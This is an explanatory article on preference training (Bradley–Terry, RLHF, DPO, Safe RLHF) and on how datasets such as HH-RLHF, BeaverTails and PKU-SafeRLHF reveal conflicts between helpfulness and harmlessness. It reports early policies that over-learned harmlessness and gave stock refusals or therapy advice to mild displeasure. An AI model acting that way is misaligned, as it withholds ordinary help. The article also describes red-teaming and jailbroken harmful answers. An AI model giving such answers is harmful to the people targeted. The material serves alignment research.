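# Prompts on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and their use in testing safety-trained language models

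## Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate training goals

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers who turn such a model into a chat assistant usually train it towards at least two goals. Helpfulness means doing what the user asked, and doing it well. Harmlessness means neither causing harm nor assisting it. Most requests, such as proofreading a cover letter, create no conflict between the two, but on some the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. Researchers collect conflict prompts, whose answers are judged one way for helpfulness and the opposite way for safety, to test whether a safety-trained model can meet both goals or only one.

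### Learning from comparisons

Much of this training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking which is better on some criterion. Preference pairs are popular partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, judgements about which of two answers is better are often easier to collect than expert answers.

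To learn from such labels, a developer needs some assumption about how they relate to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also works for rating players from the results of their games. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

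where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores split the votes evenly. A lead of 1 gives the better answer about 73% of the votes, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. The model therefore expects some labels to go to the worse answer, and it treats them as noise. It also gives each answer a single number. Accuracy, tone and danger all have to share one scale, however the annotator weighed them.

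A reward model estimates those hidden scores. It is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of text. Training teaches it to score preferred answers above rejected ones by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The meaning of the score depends entirely on the question the annotators were asked.

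Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow instructions, then collects preference data and fits a reward model to it, and finally lets the language model generate answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model towards higher scores. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is now a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The last step looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

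$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can shift towards answers unlike any that annotators compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. RLHF drew most of the attention after ChatGPT appeared, but Lambert now describes it as one component of a longer process that also includes supervised training on instructions and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

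Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the maximisation above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with parameters $\theta$:

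$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, which makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). It depends on its labels as much as RLHF does, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair reverses the direction of the update.

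### What annotators had to judge

The wording of the annotators' instructions matters because everything downstream depends on their labels. The best-known early instructions come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) deliberately defined both terms loosely and let crowdworkers, hired through online platforms, rely mostly on their own intuitions, though they did give some written guidance. For helpfulness, workers were to ask whether an answer was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, and were told that "lying isn't helpful". They were also told that an assistant should politely refuse a highly inappropriate request, so the helpfulness labels reflected some concern for harmlessness. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to make the assistant behave badly,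 for example by using toxic language or helping with a harmful goal such as planning a bank robbery. A later message to a selected group suggested that they could also count confident inaccuracy as harmful, which made honesty a consideration in both tasks.

Other teams separated helpfulness from harmlessness more sharply. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness by clarity, relevance and quality, without considering safety. An exchange counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, privacy violation and financial crime. Under rules like these, a clear and complete answer to a dangerous question counts as helpful.

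The two judgements can differ, as an invented request shows. A user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to slip into its food to make it sleep. The table gives three possible answers and the ranks an annotator following the stricter rules might assign (1 is best).

| Answer | What the user gets | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | The name of a sedative, a dose for the dog's weight and a way to hide it in meat | 1 | 3 |
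| Safe partial answer | A warning that drugging the dog could kill it, then a draft note to the owner, advice on keeping a noise diary and the usual route for a complaint | 2 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | One sentence declining to help | 3 | 2 |

The partial answer ranks as more harmless than the refusal because it gives an exhausted and angry person a reason not to look up the dose elsewhere. An annotator who considers only the text of the responses might rate the two as equally harmless.

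Full help and the refusal form a conflicting pair, because full help is labeled more helpful and the refusal is labeled less harmful. Full help and the partial answer also conflict. The partial answer and the refusal do not, even though the request is the same, because the partial answer is both more helpful and less harmful. The user can get most of what they want, a night's sleep, without the sedative, but anyone who compared only full help with a refusal would conclude that the user's wish and the dog's safety are incompatible.

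### The first measurements of the tension

Bai and colleagues collected their data in two separate sets. In both, a worker chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn picked one of two candidate replies, from which the conversation continued. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, workers red-teamed the model, meaning they attacked it to find its faults, and picked the more *harmful* reply, which was then treated as the worse of the two in training.

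The helpfulness data contained about 118,000 comparisons from three rounds of collection, and the red-teaming data contained about 44,000, nearly all from the first round. The labels were noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anyone who later claims that two labels on a pair conflict has to account for this much disagreement between people answering the same question.

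Bai and colleagues measured the conflict most cleanly in their reward models, which they call preference models. They trained a series of them on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons so that the amount of data could not explain the result. Then they checked how often each model picked the preferred answer in unseen pairs of both kinds. Models trained on only one kind scored far below chance on the other. If the two goals were unrelated, these models would have scored near 50% on the kind they had not seen. Scoring well below that means that the features one group of workers rewarded were features of the losing answer in the other group's conversations.

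Mixed training largely fixed this, especially in larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so at applying the right standard to each.

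The tension also appeared in the finished assistants. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred a model trained only for helpfulness to one trained for both goals, but the helpfulness-only model was far easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. The size and direction of this preference depended on the prompts. On a separate set written by professional writers, crowdworkers preferred the answers of the model trained for both goals to the writers' own 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpfulness-only model.

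Earlier in the project, many policies failed more crudely, giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Reward scores indicated that these policies had over-learned harmlessness and under-learned helpfulness. During training, their scores on red-teaming prompts had climbed to the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while their scores on helpfulness prompts were in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues think this happened because a stock refusal probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and learning when to give one takes much less skill than learning to be useful.

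Bai and colleagues also attribute some of the tension in their 2022 results to the way they gathered the data. Red-teaming workers always chose the worse reply, so the data contained many examples of what not to say but, after the opening turn, almost none of a skilful response to a harmful request. They call the missing behaviour "hostage negotiation", in which the assistant explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. The partial answer about the dog is a small example. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and they advised other researchers to have workers choose the better reply instead. They still expected some of the tension to be real, with caution slightly reducing performance.

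Anthropic released the comparisons as a public dataset, HH-RLHF (HH stands for helpful and harmless), and researchers still train on it. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses its roughly 160,000 samples to train a recent open model. A serious limitation for studying conflict is that each pair has only one label, for helpfulness or for harm, depending on which task the worker was doing. The below-chance scores show that the two collections conflict overall, but not that any particular pair of answers would have received opposite labels. Showing that requires both labels on the same pair. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes itself as the first dataset to provide them. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also provides them, along with three grades of severity for harmful answers.

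Average scores can hide failures on conflicting prompts even when the labels are good. Suppose a test has 45 ordinary requests, 45 plainly malicious ones and ten like the request about the dog. A model that handles the first ninety perfectly and fails the other ten scores 90%, and so does a model that fails one prompt in ten of every kind. Reporting helpfulness and harmlessness separately does not help much if helpfulness is measured on ordinary requests and harmlessness on malicious ones, because a model can score well on both by classifying every request as one or the other and then answering or refusing accordingly. Such a model would respond to the request about the dog with either the sedative or the one-line refusal, and neither average would change noticeably. Bai and colleagues suspected that their preference models were doing something close to this, and they acknowledged that they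 had studied essentially average-case behaviour and left the worst case for later work.

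## How conflicting pairs and prompts are identified

To find conflicting pairs, researchers need a dual preference, which means that the same two answers are compared once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Few public datasets provide this. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, found only two alternatives to it with comparisons on both criteria, one of them BeaverTails. Much of the later work on conflict uses PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same Peking University group as BeaverTails.

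### Two datasets with two labels on each pair

*BeaverTails* pairs questions that people wrote to provoke harmful answers with several answers to each from the open model Alpaca-7B. Many of the questions came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. More than 70 crowdworkers first judged whether each question-answer pair was safe as a whole, under the same 14-category rule that Dai and colleagues used. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness regardless of harm and once for harmlessness. The larger release covers 16,851 prompts, with 361,903 comparisons on each criterion.

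PKU-SafeRLHF follows the same plan with more prompts, more categories and more use of AI. Language models wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts. For each of 19 harm categories, Ji and colleagues wrote safety guidelines and 30 example questions, then asked a model for three new questions of increasing severity that would break the guidelines. A further step added a plausible background to some questions, such as a grievance against an employer. The prompts are therefore mostly harmful requests, so conflict rates measured on them do not apply to everyday use.

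The answers came from three Alpaca models built on Meta's Llama family. After generating a first answer, a model produced ten more candidates. Ji and colleagues kept the three least similar to the first, removed garbled text and picked the second answer in the pair at random from what remained. Choosing dissimilar answers gives annotators differences to compare, but the resulting pairs are not typical of what one model would produce if asked the same question twice.

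A team of 28 annotators labeled the data with suggestions from GPT-4. They gave each of 265,000 question–answer pairs a safety label, following the BeaverTails rule that a dangerous question with a safe answer counts as safe. Unsafe pairs also received one or more harm categories and a severity level:

- Minor harm is slight, and people can recover from it without outside help. Mistreating a single pet falls here.
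- Moderate harm can injure or even kill individuals and calls for professional or government intervention.
- Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

Annotators then compared the two answers to each prompt. For helpfulness, accuracy came first, followed by the amount of relevant information, conciseness and how well the answer followed the instructions. Under the guidelines, annotators applied these criteria to harmful answers without deducting for harm. In one example, two answers explain how to steal company secrets, and the shorter one is rated more helpful. The criteria also apply to refusals. When a user asks how to hurt someone with acid, a refusal that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice is more helpful than a one-line apology. For harmlessness, annotators had to choose the safer answer even when both had the same severity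 level, unless the texts were almost identical.

The annotators also weighed the two criteria against each other to give a single preference. The dataset has 166,800 preference records in total. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) describes a release with 83,400 entries, exactly half that number, so the larger figure may count two records for each pair of answers. Only the dual preferences can show a conflict, because a single preference doesn't show which criterion decided it.

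### Which label patterns are conflicts

Either answer in a pair can be safe or unsafe, and the more helpful one may or may not be the less harmful one. In the table, A is always the more helpful answer. The examples in the third and sixth rows come from Ji and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| A (more helpful) | B (less helpful) | Less harmful | Conflict? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
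| Safe | Safe | A | No | A refusal with useful advice; a curt refusal that insults the user a little |
| Safe | Safe | B | Yes | A careful overview of a risky subject; a refusal to discuss it |
| Safe | Unsafe | A | No | Advice to see a lawyer; a way to hide a bribe |
| Unsafe | Safe | B | Yes | Working instructions for a crime; a refusal |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | A | No | A clear tip for a petty theft; a muddled plan for a violent one |
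| Unsafe | Unsafe | B | Yes | Two explanations of how to break into a government database |

In two other possible combinations, an unsafe answer would rank as less harmful than a safe one. The BeaverTails rules exclude both because they place every safe answer above every harmful one.

The bribery example shows that a plainly criminal request does not always produce a conflict. The user wanted to pay off an official to settle a lawsuit. One answer described how to do it, and the other warned that bribery is illegal and recommended an attorney. Annotators judged the second answer both more helpful and less harmful. In the database example, they marked the first answer as more helpful and the second as less harmful, although both were unsafe and had the highest severity level.

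The pattern in the fourth row, dangerous help against a refusal, may be far from the most common, though it is what people discussing conflict usually have in mind. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The model judged 82.2% of the answers labeled *safer* to be unsafe, and only 16.0% of the pairs contrasted a safe chosen answer with an unsafe rejected one. These figures imply that both answers were unsafe in about four pairs out of five. A conflict in such a pair is about which of two unsafe answers is worse, and the pair gives a model trained on it no safe answer to learn from.

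When pairs of responses have human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers can simply select the pairs where the two labels favor different responses. They can also use the labels to exclude conflicting pairs. To check safety, *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* used only benign pairs on which the two labels agreed, about 9,700 in all.

### How common conflicts are, and how many are noise

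Ji and colleagues do not report what share of PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs conflict. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a pair as conflicting when at least two objectives have different labels, and find conflicts in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, which rates ordinary answers for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, they find conflicts in 11.86% of pairs with three objectives and 17.94% with five. The share rises with the number of objectives because a disagreement between any two is enough to count as a conflict.

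The helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict in 53.83% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if they were unrelated. Across the dataset as a whole, knowing which answer is more helpful therefore barely helps predict which is less harmful. Real conflicts and real agreements may be about equally common, or the labels may be too noisy to show a stronger relationship.

Agreement between annotators gives some idea of how noisy the labels are. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, but on the helpfulness comparison only 62.39% and on the harmlessness comparison only 60.91%. For a rough estimate of how this affects a count of conflicts, suppose every comparison has a correct answer, and annotators miss it independently and equally often on every pair. The agreement rates then imply that about 25% of individual helpfulness labels and 27% of harmlessness labels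 are wrong. At those error rates, a dataset with no real conflicts would still show opposite labels on about 38% of its pairs. An observed share of 53.83% would imply that roughly two-thirds of all pairs really conflict, and that about a quarter of the recorded conflicts are errors. The assumptions are crude, since annotators surely make more mistakes on close comparisons than on easy ones, but a single pair of opposite labels is clearly weak evidence of a conflict.

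Reported agreement is higher for PKU-SafeRLHF, at 82.3% between crowdworkers and GPT-4, 83.8% between crowdworkers and researchers, and 88.2% between project managers and researchers. Ji and colleagues give one figure for each pair of roles and do not separate safety labels from comparisons, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those for BeaverTails. The annotators had also seen GPT-4's suggestions, which probably raised their agreement with it. Batches went through three rounds of spot checks, by GPT-4, a quality team and the researchers, and Ji and colleagues sent back those that failed GPT-4's check.

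Asking annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately seems to reduce the noise in their labels somewhat. In Dai and colleagues' data, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference probably arises because annotators weigh the same trade-off differently.

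Labels can also change because the standard changes. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels with judgements under a stricter policy based on the rules of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Many of the labels that flipped were for borderline answers that neutrally presented facts relevant to a harmful act. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators had accepted such answers, but they counted as assistance under the stricter policy. Relabeling the same pair under the original rules might correct a slip, but it would not remove this kind of disagreement. Other labels look wrong. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes a prompt asking how to hide a car's licence plate and drive off with free fuel, where the answer labeled safer gives advice on hiding the plate and the other does not help.

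### Why HH-RLHF cannot show a conflict within a pair

Each HH-RLHF pair has only one label, so nobody recorded whether an answer preferred for helpfulness was also the less harmful one. Nor does "rejected" mean "unsafe". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to check 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs, and the model classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe.

The missing label does not turn up elsewhere, because the two groups of workers did not see the same pairs. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) searched its HH-RLHF training sets for pairs that appear in both parts with reversed labels and found none. Only 0.86% of the prompts matched exactly. The paper calls the conflict in HH-RLHF distributional, meaning that it lies between two collections of conversations. The below-chance scores of Bai and colleagues' single-purpose preference models fit this description.

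### Opposite signs of two reward differences

A reward model and a cost model can supply the missing judgements for any two answers, including ones that no annotator has read. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, use this method. Let $R_h$ be the helpfulness score and $R_s$ the harmlessness score, obtained by reversing the sign of the cost so that higher is safer. Two answers $y_0$ and $y_1$ to a prompt $x$ conflict if

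$$\big(R_h(x,y_0)-R_h(x,y_1)\big)\,\big(R_s(x,y_0)-R_s(x,y_1)\big) < 0.$$

The rule is consistent and takes little effort to apply, and the scores show how large each difference is. Its weakness is that scores almost never tie, so even two very similar answers count as a conflict if one scores slightly higher on helpfulness and the other slightly higher on harmlessness.

Vu and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of answers written by their trained models, and they divide the pairs into informative and uninformative conflicts. The table gives the first answer's score minus the second's, and the last column is calculated from these differences. In their experiment, simulated annotators choose labels at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a pair with conflicting scores can still receive two labels that agree.

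| Request | Answers compared | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Chance of opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Purported address; refusal | +10.09 | −45.38 | over 99% |
| Help with a phishing website | Refusal offering help with a legitimate site; bare refusal | +16.87 | −6.19 | over 99% |
| A senator's home address | Two refusals with the same ending | −0.25 | +2.69 | 55% |
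| Manipulating people emotionally | Two bare refusals | +1.98 | −2.62 | 83% |

The first pair is a real trade-off because the answer that supplies the address helps the user at the senator's expense. The two refusals of the same request also differ in opposite directions on helpfulness and harmlessness, but choosing between them involves no real trade-off. A helpfulness gap of 0.25 corresponds to a 56–44 split among annotators, so the pair's two labels would conflict only slightly more often than if each were decided by a coin flip. The two refusals about manipulation are a little further apart in score, but neither is an example of how to be both useful and safe.

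The phishing pair is harder to classify. Vu and colleagues call it informative because the first answer's advantage in helpfulness is much larger than its disadvantage in harmlessness. But both answers refuse to help with the crime, and their harmlessness scores, 12.31 and 18.50, are well above zero, the boundary a cost model is trained to set between harmful and harmless. If an answer only has to be safe, the pair involves no trade-off and the first answer is better. The pair is a conflict only if more harmlessness is always preferable, even between two acceptable answers.

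Requiring a minimum gap on both criteria would filter out trivial conflicts. A minimum of 3 would keep the first two pairs in the table and drop the others. The threshold is partly arbitrary, since the two models need not use comparable scales, and it does not guard against the models' confident mistakes. One of Vu and colleagues' test prompts asks what Silk Road, a defunct online black market, was. An answer with invented founders scores 5.56 points lower on helpfulness than a more accurate one, but 2.21 points higher on harmlessness. The sign rule therefore counts the pair as a conflict between safety and usefulness, although the question is about recent history.

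On PKU-SafeRLHF, 50–60% of the pairs that Vu and colleagues' method chose for labeling were conflicts. This figure does not estimate the share of conflicts in the dataset, because their models wrote new answers and the method selects pairs whose labels are likely to change the model. That selection favours conflicting pairs, since a model's ranking of the two answers cannot match both the helpfulness label and the harmlessness label. Later training experiments address whether such pairs are good training material.

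### Measuring conflict in a whole dataset

A third approach measures how much the goals in a dataset interfere with one another, without examining individual pairs. *Hummer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a statistic for this, Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC). Each dimension is a part of the dataset with its own criterion, such as the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

The procedure starts with a reward model trained on all $n$ dimensions. Its accuracy on held-out pairs from dimension $s$ is $u_s$. Wu and colleagues make $n$ copies of the model and train each one further on a single dimension. The copy trained on dimension $i$ now has accuracy $\bar u_{i,s}$ on dimension $s$. ADC counts only the losses on the other dimensions, squares them and takes the average:

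$$\mathrm{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\Big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\;0\}\Big)^2.$$

With two dimensions, if extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 percentage points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 8 points, ADC is $(100+64)/2 = 82$. Gains count as zero, so an improvement on one dimension cannot cancel a loss on another. Squaring makes one large loss count for more than several small ones with the same total.

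Wu and colleagues report an ADC of 85.04 for HH-RLHF and 67.23 for UltraFeedback, a dataset with four dimensions including truthfulness and instruction following. If accuracy is measured in percentage points, these values correspond to typical losses of about 9 and 8 points. ADC can therefore detect the conflict in HH-RLHF, which no search through its pairs could find. In a second test that supports this result, Wu and colleagues gave the HH-RLHF reward model pairs of answers, one safe and one that an attacker had tricked a model into giving. Further training on helpfulness raised the rate at which the reward model preferred the harmful answer by 6.2 percentage points, and further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5.

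ADC reflects more than opposition. Neural networks often get worse at one task when they train on another, even if the tasks don't conflict. Wu and colleagues' simulation, which draws the changes in accuracy at random around zero, yields a higher ADC when the changes are more widely spread. An unstable reward model could therefore raise the ADC of a dataset whose labels never disagree.

Wu and colleagues also built a dataset, Hummer, to have little conflict. GPT-4 annotated 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and named 37 dimensions, which it then merged into six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 scored every pair on all six, and Wu and colleagues assigned each pair to the dimension with the largest gap between the two answers. Hummer's ADC was 14.35, or 11.04 with a sampling method that gives more training data to whichever dimension is lagging. A stricter version,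 which drops the roughly one-fifth of pairs with a gap below 0.5, has an ADC of 9.62. These low values are weak evidence about conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because harmlessness is not among the six dimensions. Assigning each pair to one dimension also discards the other five judgements, including any that favoured the other answer.

### From a pair to a prompt

Opposite labels and opposite score differences describe a pair of answers. Classifying a *prompt* as conflicting requires another rule, and different rules select different prompts. For example, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) tests models on 100 held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for which the preference and safety labels disagree. Those labels apply to answers written by Alpaca models, and the answers that the tested models write to the same prompts may not conflict in this way.

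A researcher might call a prompt with more than two answers conflicting if any two of them conflict, but the result then depends heavily on the number of answers. In the smaller BeaverTails release, about 75% of prompts have three answers and 21% have six. Two unrelated rankings match completely one time in six when there are three answers, but only one time in 720 when there are six. Nearly every prompt with six answers would qualify, largely because it has more answers. Under a stricter rule, a prompt is conflicting only if the most helpful answer is not also the least harmful. The request about the neighbour's dog is conflicting under both rules, since full help ranks first for helpfulness and the safe partial answer ranks first for harmlessness.

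The choice of models that write the answers matters just as much. Vu and colleagues print four answers to the request for the senator's address, whose helpfulness ranking is the reverse of their harmlessness ranking, so all six pairs conflict. Three pair the purported address with a refusal, and the other three pair two refusals that end in the same sentence. Without the one model that gave an address, the data would no longer contain the real trade-off, but the prompt would still count as conflicting under the sign rule.

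For the phishing request, a small change in wording removes the conflict. In the table, the refusal that offers help with a legitimate website conflicts with a second model's bare refusal. A third model also refused, in slightly different words, and scored −10.50 for helpfulness and 11.44 for harmlessness. The refusal with the offer scores higher than the third model's on both criteria, by 22.31 and 0.87 points. A dataset with the third model's refusal instead of the second's would therefore show the two criteria agreeing on this request.

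Li and colleagues use this dependence on the available answers to remove conflicts. Given a conflicting pair, they look for a new answer that scores higher than both originals on every objective, so that comparing it with either one produces no conflict. This condition is hard to meet when annotators judge helpfulness without regard to safety. The partial answer about the dog does not meet it, because full help still ranks above it for helpfulness. If the harmful thing is exactly what the user asked for, any safe answer has to withhold it, and under these rules it may never be as helpful as full compliance. The conflict then lies in the request itself. Researchers can show that a conflict was avoidable by finding an answer that beats both originals. If they find none, they still cannot prove that the request itself causes the conflict, because a better model might write one.

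## What the mathematics says about conflicting preferences

When two answers have scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the simplest way to settle a conflict between them is a weighted sum. Helpfulness gets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, harmlessness gets the rest, and the answer with the higher total wins. If one answer leads by $\Delta_h$ on helpfulness and trails by $\Delta_s$ on harmlessness, its overall lead is $w\Delta_h - (1-w)\Delta_s$, which is zero at the break-even weight

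$$w^* = \frac{\Delta_s}{\Delta_h + \Delta_s}.$$

In the request for a senator's address, the response giving a purported address scores 10.09 higher than the refusal on helpfulness and 45.38 lower on harmlessness. The break-even weight on helpfulness is $45.38/55.47$, or about 0.82, and the harmful answer scores higher overall only above that weight. In the phishing pair, the refusal that offers help with a legitimate site scores 16.87 higher than the bare refusal on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness, so it scores higher overall at any helpfulness weight above about 0.27. With equal weights, the sensible answer scores higher in both pairs.

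A small change in the helpfulness weight near its break-even value can reverse a model's behaviour. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a helpfulness weight of 0.80 divides the odds of giving the address by about 23,000, and a weight of 0.84 multiplies them by about 190,000.

These weights are less precise than they look, because raw scores from two separately trained models share no natural unit. Halving every harmlessness score would preserve the cost model's rankings but move the break-even weights to 0.69 and 0.16. Training settings can also change the scale. Dai and colleagues, for instance, penalized large scores in their second and third rounds of training but not in the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores gives the odds that an annotator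 prefers one to the other. Those odds measure how reliably annotators agree, not how much the difference matters, so the gap may be large just because almost all annotators agree that one answer is slightly ruder.

Even with a common unit, one weight may not suit every prompt. Vu and colleagues give five more pairs in which a safe answer with useful advice competes with a bare refusal, and their break-even weights run from 0.08 to 0.42. Any weight between 0.42 and 0.82 therefore handles all seven pairs well. But a harmful answer could lead a refusal by 15 on helpfulness, with harmlessness scores of −5 for the answer and 3 for the refusal. The break-even weight would then be 0.35, and a weight low enough to reject the harmful answer would also reject some of the useful safe answers. This can happen because a weighted sum depends only on the gaps between scores. A fall in harmlessness from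 20 to 14 between two safe answers lowers the sum nearly as much as a fall from 3 to −5, although only the second crosses from harmless to harmful.

### Safe RLHF: a limit instead of a weight

Dai and colleagues' method, Safe RLHF, looks for the most helpful policy that stays within a limit on harm. For that it needs a cost model whose zero means something. Comparisons alone cannot provide one, because they determine only the gaps between costs. Dai and colleagues therefore also use the annotators' safety labels. Each answer gets a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if the answer is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer, the cost model $C$ minimises the average of

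$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

The difference between the two costs trains the model to rank the answers. The sign terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. For a harmless answer, the sign term adds 0.13 to the loss if the cost is −2 and 2.13 if the cost is 2. Dai and colleagues show that this still fits the Bradley–Terry model if each answer is also compared with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero, on the boundary between harmful and harmless.

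*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the ranking term forces the cost model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost than the other. This does little damage on its own, since the costs can satisfy the ranking and both stay below zero, as −5 and −2 do. More worryingly, in some of the paper's examples the cost model heavily penalizes harmless answers that contain words such as "lock picking" or "dangerous", whatever the context. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds put 85.83% of test answers on the correct side of zero. Limiting the model's cost therefore limits harm only approximately.

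Ideally, Dai and colleagues would have required $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer the policy might give. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's helpfulness score, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues used $d=0$ in the first round and $d=3$ afterwards, which required an average cost of −3 or lower.

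The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\big)\Big].$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the policy maximises $R-\lambda C$. This is the weighted sum again, with a helpfulness weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$. The difference is that $\lambda$ changes during training. After each update of the policy, Dai and colleagues estimate the average cost from a moving average of recent scores and set

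$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C]+d\big),$$

where $\alpha$ controls the speed. Take their third-round settings, $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.04$ and $d=3$. If the average cost is 2, the policy exceeds its limit by 5, so $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.2 and $\lambda$ goes from 1 to 1.22. The helpfulness weight drops from 0.50 to 0.45. If the average cost is −8, the policy has 5 points to spare, $\lambda$ falls to 0.82 and the helpfulness weight rises to 0.55. The size of the adjustment depends on $\lambda$ itself. After a long safe period has brought $\lambda$ down to 0.1, exceeding the limit by 5 raises it by only 2%, so the penalty is slow to return.

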